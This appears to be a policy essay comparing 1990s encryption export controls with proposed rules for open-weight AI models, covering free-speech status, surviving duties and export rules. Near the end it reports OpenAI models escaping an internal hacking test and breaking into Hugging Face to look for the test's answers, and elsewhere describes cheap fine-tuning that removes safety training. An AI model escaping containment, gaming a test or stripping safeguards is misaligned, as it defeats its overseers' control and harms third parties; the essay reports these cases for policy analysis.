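None of these cases involved a model's weights, and no court appears to have decided whether publishing them is speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) are among the researchers studying the question, in *Securing the Weights*. Even whether the output of a large language model (LLM) is speech is in dispute. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes an early ruling in which a judge faulted the defendants for failing "to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

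The argument for protecting weights as speech can begin with *Junger* and *Corley*. A layperson cannot read weights, but the same is true of source code and object code, and the Second Circuit accepted both as communication between specialists. Researchers share weights so that others can check their results and study how a model represents knowledge. Weights also do nothing until someone loads them into other software, as Defense Distributed's lawyers say of its gun files. Blackman and Flores add that courts treat threats and incitement as speech despite their practical effects, and then decide when the government may punish them. They want courts to follow the same two steps for code.

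A second argument for protection is that a ban on weights might violate the rights of people who use the model to write, or who want to read what it produces, even if nobody reads the weights themselves. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, opposes general protection but concedes that the government likewise could not ban the sale of a video game just because its object code is not itself protected. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues more broadly that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models.

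Rozenshtein replies, correctly, that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. But a novelist whose subject every hosted service refuses to discuss, or a broadcaster that needs to retrain a model in a language no company supports, might lose the only practical way to use a model if weights were banned.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights themselves. He compares a toy model's source code with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot tell what the list of numbers means without running it or analysing it by computer. People use weights mainly to make a machine perform calculations.

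This holds even though researchers learn from weights. Kerr's example is a padlock, which a student may understand best by taking it apart, but selling padlocks is still not speech. Interpretability researchers seem to study weights in much the same way. Rozenshtein considers whether weights might instead qualify as scientific data, since they are in a sense a compressed version of the training material, but answers that people seldom use them to describe anything. Weights also differ from the source code in *Junger* because a training program sets them and nobody chooses the individual numbers, whereas a programmer writes source code line by line.

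Under the Third Circuit's test, a developer relying on the weights alone would therefore probably struggle to show that the First Amendment applies. The question is more open in the Sixth Circuit, because *Junger* gave function no role in deciding coverage but dealt only with source code. Rozenshtein also allows that someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, in which case the First Amendment would apply, though the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. A legislature should assume that at least one court will apply that standard, and should leave research papers and source code out of any restriction on weights, since both have much firmer protection.

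### Which duties are most exposed to challenge

No court has compared the kinds of duty a legislature might impose on open-weight developers. The cases suggest that a licence to publish would be most exposed to a free-speech challenge, followed by mandatory disclosure, mandatory testing, liability after harm, and rules on use.

A licence requirement carries the most legal risk because it is a prior restraint if the First Amendment covers weights. Judge Patel struck down two versions of the encryption licence, the second from a department that had just rewritten the rules. Congress could reduce the risk by setting narrow technical criteria and providing prompt court review of each refusal. The size of the risk is uncertain because Judge Richey upheld a licence requirement even after treating the code as speech, and a court that found weights purely functional would not consider prior restraint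 at all.

A law that makes a company publish a statement compels speech, whether or not the company's model weights count as speech. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged one such law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end. He considered the summaries commercial speech and applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, noting that the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. As of June, xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit.

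Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgments. The Ninth Circuit let a city require shops to warn customers about mobile-phone radiation, but it blocked a California law that made online services give their opinion on risks to children. This distinction affects California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and information about their risk assessments. A duty to publish a framework that the company already follows looks fairly safe, because the Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state may require social media companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. A duty to tell the public how dangerous a model is would be easier to challenge in court, because it requires an opinion on a contested subject.

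Mandatory testing mostly regulates conduct, since a company can test its model and keep the results without saying anything to the public. The risk of a free-speech challenge grows if the law forbids release until the tests are finished, and grows further if an official can block release because of the results. The rule then works as a licence, and a court may treat it as one. A legislature can avoid much of this risk by requiring the tests but letting the developer decide whether to publish the model, though this sacrifices some safety.

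Liability after harm ranks slightly lower because nobody needs permission to publish. It still raises speech questions when the injury comes from words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 case about a mushroom book, the Ninth Circuit worried that the threat of liability would discourage authors from sharing ideas, and distinguished the book from aeronautical charts. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, including one over allegedly bad medical advice from ChatGPT. A developer in such a case would compare its model to the mushroom book. If someone used published weights to break into a hospital's network, aeronautical charts would be the closer comparison. Krause wrote that the First Amendment does not absolutely protect manufacturers when defective code in their products causes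 damage.

Rules on use are least open to a First Amendment challenge when they punish conduct that would be illegal with any tool, such as fraud or breaking into computers. The government can prosecute someone who used a model's weights to steal without deciding whether the weights are speech. A rule against using a model to write lawful things, such as political satire, would restrict speech directly, and it would face strict scrutiny if it singled out particular subjects.

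## Why did the encryption controls collapse, and which duties survived?

The US government dropped most of its encryption controls, although no court had forced it to. Vice President Al Gore announced the decision on September 16, 1999, and the new rules took effect on January 14, 2000. By the time of the announcement, online trade depended on strong encryption, foreign companies were selling it, and the House of Representatives was about to vote on a bill to free American exports. The government had also failed several times to make exported encryption easier for its own agencies to read.

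### Weak keys as the price of export

The strength of an encryption product depends partly on the length of its key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,000 times as many.

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to quickly approve exports of products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. Keys of that length were too weak to protect a company's personnel records. The NSA had reason to dislike the deal too, because its interception equipment had a fraction of a second to determine whether a message was worth recording. Even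 weak encryption would make this difficult if people used it for just a few percent of the world's messages.

The limit applied only to exports, but it also weakened products at home. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Maintaining a stronger domestic version cost money and made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Netscape offered two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. The stronger version was enough trouble to get that most users in the United States ended up with the weaker one. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to value export controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one.

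### The Clipper chip and key recovery

In April 1993 the government offered companies strong encryption that they could export freely if it gave the police access. The Clipper chip used an 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA. Each chip had its own permanent key, which would be split between two government agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent a copy of that call's key, encrypted so that only someone with the permanent key could read it. Police with authority for a wiretap could record this copy, collect the two shares of the permanent key and decrypt the call.

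AT&T had already announced a telephone scrambler with ordinary encryption. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials persuaded the company to use Clipper instead and promised to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model and was the only company to build a full product around Clipper.

The NSA gave Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's laboratories, a sample of a related device to experiment with. In 1994 he found that the chip's check on the access field was too weak. A user could send a false field that the receiving chip accepted but the police could not use. The call would still be fully protected by the NSA's cipher, so a criminal could have used the chip to escape government wiretaps.

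The finding made the front page of the *New York Times*, but Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves and spies. Clipper also required special hardware when ordinary software could encrypt messages at almost no cost. Criminals had little reason to choose a product that the government had said it could decrypt.

Key recovery was a later version of the same idea. From the end of 1996, companies had to promise to develop it if they wanted to export 56-bit products. In September 1998, before the two-year scheme had run out, the government allowed 56-bit exports without that promise. Diffie and Landau call this "too little, too late", because customers had come to expect 128-bit keys, which seemed to cost no more to use.

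The promise also damaged the companies that made it. A committee advising the Commerce Department reported in September 1998 that foreign governments and security firms often told customers that all American encryption contained a back door. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) quotes the committee's warning that the policy had hurt the credibility of American security products. Although the government could easily impose key recovery on companies that needed its licence, it couldn't make foreign customers buy products that included it.

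### Evidence that the controls were failing

Foreign customers had many alternatives to American encryption products. In December 1997, a long-running survey listed 656 encryption products made in 29 countries outside the United States. When Hoffman and colleagues updated it in May 1999, they found 805 products from 35 countries. At least 167 of these products used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977. The researchers judged the foreign products comparable in quality to American ones, on average.

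These counts don't show how many customers the foreign products had. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that wanted looser controls, also helped pay for the 1999 survey, and two of its five authors worked for a security company. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets. Officials could also point out that much of the foreign supply came from friendly countries, which might agree to similar controls. But even the 1996 study reported that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their products.

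The German company Brokat is better evidence of lost business. It entered online banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998, according to the advisory committee, it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so an American company that could not offer strong encryption could lose the sale of a whole banking system.

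Officials also had trouble defending the level of encryption they did allow. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, revealed a machine that had broken a DES message in 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days, on a network of tens of thousands of computers. The EFF machine had cost less than $250,000 and taken less than a year to build. At 88 billion keys a second, it could try every 56-bit key in about nine and a half days and every 40-bit key in about 13 seconds.

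EFF was campaigning against the controls, but nobody had to take its word that its DES-cracking machine worked, because the machine had found the right answer in a public contest. According to EFF, officials had claimed that decrypting one DES message would take months on a network costing millions. EFF published the machine's full design as a printed book because the export rules made it risky to post the same text online.

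Two years earlier, the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) had offered the most authoritative criticism of the controls. The National Research Council spent 18 months on the study at the request of Congress. Many opponents of the controls expected it to support the government, because former officials filled much of the panel. Thirteen of the sixteen members also received security clearances, so officials could not easily object that the panel had missed the secret evidence. The study concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages and that companies should be able to export DES easily. It recommended relaxing the controls step by step without abolishing them. The Clinton administration responded that autumn with the key recovery scheme, so the report had little immediate effect.

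### Why the government gave way in 1999

Diffie and Landau name the internet as the most conspicuous cause of the collapse. It created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore and made information harder to keep inside the country. They also stress open-source software, whose source code anyone can use and change. The controls were based on the assumption that an identifiable company made and sold a finished product, but open-source programs often came from loose groups of volunteers in many countries. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it themselves.

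Both authors worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in free exports, but the government gave a similar explanation. *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000), the Commerce Department's guide for exporters, describes the changes as a response to market demand and new technology, and later to a looser policy in Europe.

Foreign availability alone does not explain why the controls collapsed when they did. Researchers had been counting foreign products since 1993, and Clinton's 1996 order allowed officials to keep the controls even if similar products were available abroad. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says only that the 1999 count "arguably" led to changes. By the late 1990s the same foreign products threatened much larger American businesses, because banks and shops were moving online and would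 not buy software without strong encryption.

These businesses had allies in Congress. Members had introduced bills to loosen the controls since 1996, but never with enough support to override a veto. In 1999 all five committees with jurisdiction over the House bill approved it. A Senate committee approved a separate bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Gore made his announcement as the House bill was heading for a vote, and Congress took neither bill further. By changing the regulations itself, the administration kept the power to change them again. Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

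Inside the government, support for the controls had weakened. Officials had begun to defend them in public by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and their proposals increasingly met the needs of police who had a court order. Those proposals did little for intelligence agencies, which wanted to search foreign communications secretly and in bulk. Diffie and Landau say these agencies became less vocal in their support. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies were unlikely to build strong security into products they couldn't export.

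The lawsuits probably mattered most for source code. By loosening the rules, the government avoided the risk of a Supreme Court ruling in Bernstein's case. But the new rules also lifted controls on the finished products of Netscape and Microsoft, which a victory for Bernstein would not have done, because he was suing for the right to publish source code. Commercial pressure better explains that larger change.

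Europe then pushed the United States to loosen its controls further. In 1998 the administration had persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to lift controls on mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits, but each country could apply the agreement as it saw fit. Reports that an American-led surveillance network was intercepting European business communications turned European governments against the policy. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on encryption trade among its members and close partners. The United States announced matching changes a month later.

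Diffie and Landau reckon that the controls held back the spread of encryption for forty of their fifty years. The controls worked best when few people outside governments wanted encryption and most of those who did bought it from a handful of companies.

### What the weakened ciphers cost later

Weak encryption remained in software already in use after the law changed. When a browser connects to a secure website, they first agree on an encryption method. Many web servers kept supporting the old "export-grade" methods so that they could still serve old browsers.

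In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK that took advantage of this. An attacker between a browser and a server could alter their opening messages so that the server offered a 512-bit export key. Public-key encryption needs much longer keys than ciphers like DES, and 512 bits had long been too few. Modern browsers should have refused the key, but bugs made many of them accept it. SecurityWeek reported that breaking one such key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Attack of the week* (2015) that attackers could take that long because generating new keys takes a lot of computation, so servers tended to reuse them.

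Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that, when FREAK was disclosed, 26.3 percent of all servers offering secure web connections were exposed because they accepted export keys. Among servers with certificates that browsers trusted, the share was 36.7 percent. Green's list of affected sites included those of the White House, the tax authorities and the NSA.

A related attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the connection protocol, so even a browser without bugs could be attacked. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* reports that the researchers spent a week on calculations for each of the two most common export settings, after which they could break an individual connection in about a minute. The attack worked against 8.4 percent of the 539,000 secure websites they found among the million most popular domains.

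These figures count servers open to attack, not actual attacks. Operators fixed many servers quickly, and within about a week of the FREAK announcement, the exposed share of servers with trusted certificates had fallen to 6.5 percent. Still, a restriction meant to help American agencies read foreign messages had left ordinary users exposed fifteen years after the government dropped it. Even after the government announced the repeal, thousands of operators had to change their own servers to remove the weak ciphers.

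### What remained after January 2000

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most of the world, though several duties remained. Whether they could export a product now depended on the type of product, the customer and whether the source code was public, rather than on key length.

Anyone who posted encryption source code online had to send the bureau the web address or a copy of the code by the time it went up. An e-mail was enough, and the bureau estimated that it would take five minutes. The publisher did not have to wait for permission. *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* says officials might spot-check these notices but would not reply to them. People who later used the code did not have to send another notice, and foreign companies could build products from it without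 a review. The duty therefore fell only on the publisher, who could easily meet it when posting the code.

Diffie and Landau thought the notice requirement served little purpose, because American intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. They also suspected that even this light duty might be an unconstitutional prior restraint. In March 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the requirement for code that uses standard cryptography. It kept the requirement for non-standard methods, broadly meaning unpublished ones that no recognised standards body has approved. This spared most open-source programmers, while the government still received notice of the code its analysts were least likely to know already.

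**Classification and reporting for commercial products.** A company had to submit each encryption product for a technical review before exporting it. If the bureau raised no objection within 30 days, the company could ship to private customers. From October 2000, it could ship to the European Union and eight other countries as soon as it had filed its review request. The bureau described the review as a way to classify products, not to delay or block sales. A copy of each request went to an office at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, so the agency could learn how a product worked before it spread.

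The review applied even when a company built its product from free public code, because the company was still identifiable and had something to lose. Some sellers also had to report their exports afterwards, though the 2000 rule removed this requirement for many products. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence unless the product was an ordinary retail one. The October changes lifted that licence requirement for the European Union and the eight partners.

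**Bars on knowing supply.** The 2000 rule still barred companies from knowingly shipping encryption to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, or to other parties under sanctions. But the Bureau of Export Administration stated that posting source code where anyone could download it would not count as "knowledge" of a forbidden export. Publishers of such code no longer had to check where visitors came from, which the 1996 rule had required. A programmer was therefore not responsible if an unknown reader in Tehran downloaded the code, but could still break the law by sending it to a customer there. The export regulations no longer cover public source code once its publisher has given any required notice, so this bar now applies mainly to products that remain under control.

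**Duties on network operators.** The government had more success regulating telephone companies than controlling encryption software. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to build their networks to allow lawful police wiretaps. Diffie and Landau, who opposed much of the government's policy, call the act a "major victory" for the government. Carriers don't have to decrypt messages that customers have encrypted themselves, only to do what they can with equipment they control. The 2000 export rule also put a duty on telephone and internet companies. They could use any encryption product to serve the public, but needed a licence to provide services specific to a foreign government, such as running its private network.

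Police lost less than they had feared. Blaze cites official figures showing that investigators encountered encryption six times in 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. He explains that they could usually find the unencrypted message, or the key, on a computer or phone at one end of the conversation. The figures cover only wiretaps in criminal cases, so they don't measure how much foreign intelligence the NSA lost.

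The table applies the four conditions for a binding duty to these cases: the duty falls on an identifiable party within the law's reach, that party is able to perform it, a breach can be detected, and performing it lowers risk even when copies are in circulation. "Risk" here means what the government feared at the time, that foreign states and criminals would use encryption its agencies could not read.

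| Duty | Who owed it | Fate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a licence before posting encryption source code | Anyone who put it online | Replaced by notice in 2000 | The author could comply before release, but others could post copies, and equivalent code was available abroad |
| Keep foreigners from downloading | Publishers of encryption software | Dropped in 2000 for public source code and retail products | Publishers could comply only by giving up open publication, and one copy abroad was enough to defeat the purpose |
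| Limit keys to 40 or 56 bits | Exporting companies | Dropped in 2000 | Companies could comply and officials could check, but buyers could get stronger products elsewhere |
| Use the Clipper chip | Nobody; the government offered incentives | Abandoned in the 1990s | No party had to comply, and users could defeat the access feature or choose another product |
| Develop key recovery | Companies that wanted to export 56-bit products | Dropped in 1998 | Officials could check progress, but customers avoided the products and criminals could do the same |
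| Give notice of public source code | The first publisher | Survived; since 2021 only for non-standard cryptography | Cheap, possible before release and easy to check, but of little use against risk |
| Submit products for review and report some exports | Companies selling encryption | Survived in a lighter form | Sellers were identifiable and controlled their products, and the NSA learned what was on the market |
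| Do not knowingly supply sanctioned parties | Exporters | Survived, but open posting does not count as knowing supply | A seller can refuse a known customer; the bar cannot stop anonymous downloads |
| Make networks ready for lawful wiretaps | Telephone carriers | Still in force | Carriers are few and control their equipment, and police notice when a wiretap fails; messages that customers encrypt stay unreadable |

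## Where does the comparison between cryptography and model weights hold, and where does it fail?

People compared AI with cryptography before today's open-weight models existed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed four similarities: both run on general-purpose hardware, are immaterial, have many legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. It predicted that governments would turn to similar controls, and cited the export rules on cryptography as a mistake to avoid. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws the usual lesson that export controls work poorly on software people can copy at almost no cost.

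That is as true of weights as it was of PGP. But what happened to the 1990s duties also depended on who made encryption, who wanted it and what they could do with it, and the two technologies differ on these points.

### Producing and running it

Zimmermann wrote PGP between consulting jobs, with no funding, according to Phreak FM (2026). *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) points out that building a leading AI model takes years and billions of dollars. The necessary computers are also mostly in two countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent. The cost and the concentration of computers make it much easier to impose a duty on AI developers than on authors of encryption software, because a regulator can list the companies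 able to train a frontier model. None of those companies could publish a model anonymously, as a volunteer could publish an encryption program.

The list may grow, because a company can save much of the cost by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One was Moonshot, which the White House accused in July 2026 of building Kimi K3 this way. Skilled staff can also take their knowledge to another country. Still, a company that distils a frontier model needs a data centre and remains easy to identify.

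Running costs help regulators less. Any home computer of the 1990s could run PGP, so users didn't need to go through a business. Most people who want to use the largest open models have to rent computing power or use a host, and the law can put duties on these businesses much as it did on telephone carriers. But price deters few people. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. Gomes cites a Stanford report that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. As a given level of ability gets cheaper, more people can run it on their own machines, and a duty on hosts covers fewer users.

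### Understanding and changing it

A specialist can read an encryption program's source code and work out what it does. The length of its key also gave officials a simple, if crude, measure of its strength. Model weights can't be read this way, and they have no comparable measure of strength. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from Nigerian English in its training data, but outsiders can only guess. By contrast, someone who finds a security bug in open-source software can often work out why it occurs.

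A duty to submit a product for review is harder to apply to AI models than to encryption products. The NSA could study how an encryption product worked, but a model's examiners have to test what it does, and they may miss an ability because they do not know how to elicit it. Developers cannot identify a model's dangerous abilities by inspecting its weights either, which strengthens the argument for requiring tests.

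The comparison holds best on users' ability to change both technologies. Just as users could defeat the Clipper chip's police access while keeping its encryption, they can train away a model's refusals. Hosting a model does not entirely prevent this. Gomes describes an experiment in which ten training examples, costing under $0.20, undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. OpenAI could respond by screening the training data or closing the service, but nobody can do either for a downloaded copy. A duty to build a lasting safeguard into an open-weight model is therefore at least as hard to fulfil as the promise of key recovery was.

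Models also do far more than encryption programs, which makes restrictions harder to draft. A licence requirement for weights restricts every harmless use of the model as well as the dangerous ones, whereas the requirement for encryption software restricted only one function. Nobel and colleagues note that governments once considered banning narrow categories of code, such as strong encryption and tools for unlocking DVDs, but never came close to banning open-source software as a whole. Some AI proposals would in practice stop the open release of certain frontier models.

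Open-source programmers can "fork" a project by taking its source code and developing it in a new direction. With only a model's weights, they can adjust the model but cannot easily retrain it from scratch or substantially change its architecture. In their 2024 essay, Nobel and colleagues compare this to recovering a recipe from a finished cake. Users therefore depend on the original developer for the next major version, so a duty on that developer affects future models more than a duty on Zimmermann would have affected future encryption. Distillation weakens this dependence, because a competitor can train its own model on the original model's answers without the original training data.

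### Foreign supply, harm and age

Encryption products came from dozens of countries, whereas most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. But a single release can supply everyone, and Just Security describes Chinese models as spreading in ways "far harder to contain than physical supply chains". An American restriction therefore faces much the same problem as the encryption controls.

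An agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover most frontier models, whereas no two governments could have done the same for encryption. China may also have its own reasons to restrict supply. R Street's *Model Panic* reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. Because supply is concentrated in two countries, a joint obligation is more feasible than it was in the 1990s, but that concentration gives neither government a reason to trust the other's tests.

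Encryption and model weights differ most in the harm they can do. Encryption can hide a criminal's messages, but it can't break into a hospital's network. A capable model can look for flaws in the hospital's software, which its user can then repair or exploit. The Decoder reports that when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, it helped with offensive hacking without resistance. A safety obligation is easier to justify for models because officials can point to harm the model itself helps to cause, as well as to messages they cannot read.

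How much attackers benefit from open weights probably depends on the field. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei accepted that open weights widen access and competition but rejected the claim in an industry letter that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He worries most about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. A software company can often fix a flaw much faster. The argument for restricting a model is therefore stronger if tests show dangerous biological skill than if they show it can find ordinary software bugs.

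Finally, models go out of date much faster than ciphers. DES was 21 years old when EFF built its cheap machine for breaking it. By contrast, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the open-weight model most capable of hacking when AISI tested it after release, but Kimi K3, released the next month, outperformed it, according to The Decoder. A temporary delay is therefore more valuable for models than for ciphers. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can get ready before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. Even the shortest gap it measured, four months, could be enough to patch a lot of software, but it would have made little difference to a good cipher, which lasts much longer.

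Rapid turnover also makes it harder to write a rule around a named model or a fixed test score, because either may soon describe an ordinary product, as the 56-bit limit did. But an older model remains just as useful to attackers unless defences improve, and defences against a biological threat may not have improved at all by the time a better model comes out.

### The case that controls will fail again

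Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* draws the parallel with the 1990s most directly. The group advocates for cryptocurrency, which also depends on strong encryption. It argues that criminals and hostile states were never going to choose the Clipper chip, so only law-abiding people would have accepted its weaker protection. By the same logic, it calls rules that restrict AI models "friendly fire", because attackers will use whichever model suits them while defenders obey the rules and make do with less.

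R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, adds that controlling access to a model is different from controlling the ability it provides. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, to a small group of organisations. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported that older open-weight models had produced comparable results on the same software. Aisle ran many of them in parallel, using adequate models to search widely.

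Restrictions can also encourage substitutes. Stout cites research on a 2007 American rule that limited some exports to China. The rule reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents. Those goods were physical, so officials could at least stop them at a port. Stout thinks export controls achieve a delay at best, and that weights are much harder to control.

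Restrictions also take tools away from defenders. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration to reverse its June restriction on two Anthropic models. Stout adds that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, but open models running locally could check for phishing and read security logs cheaply.

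The Mythos example proves less than R Street suggests. Vidoc and Aisle searched software in which Mythos had already found flaws, and finding a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack. Kimi K3, a leading open model released three months after Mythos, never managed to run its own code in the Chrome tests, while the best closed models often did. Limiting access seems to have delayed the spread of the more dangerous skill, building working attacks, even if it did not contain the ability to find bugs.

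Coin Center also responds to the objection that frontier models cost too much for the comparison to work. It argues that the internet needed enormous investment in cables and data centres too, yet its basic protocols stayed open and companies made their money elsewhere. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that nobody will pay to train open models, but a government can still find and regulate the few companies able to train them.

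### The case that AI is easier to regulate

On the opposing reading, the encryption controls failed because encryption had many producers and was used mainly for protection, and neither condition applies to frontier AI.

Amodei makes many of the same points but doesn't ask for a ban on open weights. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would do little for safety because those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He would instead keep advanced chips from China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and require tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. His company, Anthropic, sells hosted models that compete with open ones, so it could gain from some of these rules. Still, his testing requirement has the advantage of binding developers while they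 control the weights.

Gomes opposes restricting open weights but also looks to hardware controls, because chips are easier to govern than files. However, he notes that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. Smuggling chips on that scale is still slower, costlier and easier to prosecute than copying a file.

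Nobel and colleagues support the narrower claim that the history of open-source software is a poor guide to AI. In 2024 they accepted that open weights let more people look for faults, but doubted that this would improve safety as much as it had for software, because outsiders cannot trace most faults to their source or redesign the model. In 2026 they weighed the argument that a few large companies are easier to supervise against the concern that those companies face less competitive pressure to invest in safety, and did not conclude that concentration makes regulation simple. They also warned that broad liability rules could ruin small open projects while large companies absorb the cost.

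The first reading is more convincing about models that are already public, and about restrictions that one country imposes while equivalent models are available from another. The second is more convincing about the period before publication, when a few companies have sole control of the models they have trained. Jurisdiction still limits what a government can require during that period, and Amodei himself says that testing would have to include China to be effective.

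### The Hugging Face investigation

Both sides of this argument gained a real case in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The intrusion ran from July 9 to 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). To reconstruct it, investigators had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, including real attack commands and malicious code.

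They first sent this material to leading hosted models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attack data, including the stolen credentials, stayed within the company.

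This supports Coin Center's claim that safeguards can hamper defenders without stopping attackers. In a SANS article, Rob T. Lee, who helped write a review of the incident for security managers, advises security teams to test a capable open-weight model before they need one.

But the refusals were caused by Anthropic's own safeguards, not by law, and a company can make exceptions to its safeguards. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider use of its models for security work (OpenAI, 2026). Approval in advance might have avoided much of the delay, though investigators would still have had to send sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models, wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

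OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own closed models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks and switched off the filters it uses for customers. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The case shows that a developer can lose control of a model whose weights it has never published, so a safety duty that begins at publication would come too late for some risks. Because the models were closed, the case provides no evidence about how often criminals misuse open weights or whether restricting those weights would stop attacks.

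In this case, a duty to test open-weight models before publishing them would have had a different effect from a ban on publishing certain ones, though people often discuss the two together. If Z.ai had been required only to test GLM-5.2 before publishing it, Hugging Face could still have used the model. If China had enforced a ban on publishing models with that level of hacking skill, the investigators would have had to find a weaker open model or wait for a hosted provider to give them access.

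## Can trade controls reach weights that anyone can download?

The US government has twice applied export controls to AI models themselves. In January 2025 it wrote a rule that covered the weights of advanced closed models and exempted published weights. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two hosted models. Neither measure covered weights that the public could already download. Officials have been debating what to do about downloadable weights since July, because the best of them are Chinese.

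### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule tightened controls on advanced chips and created a new control category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, even an ally, because the bureau feared that hostile states would steal them or obtain them through intermediaries.

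The category covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The bureau used the amount of computing as a rough measure of a model's ability, much as officials in the 1990s used key length to measure the strength of encryption.

The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights because the bureau judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish without a licence outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download something better. Clinton's 1996 order had let officials ignore whether comparable products were available abroad, but the Diffusion Rule made a version of that test part of the control. Each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from the licence requirement.

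The rule imposed a workable duty for the models it did cover, because a company that keeps its weights private knows where the copies are and can refuse to send one abroad.

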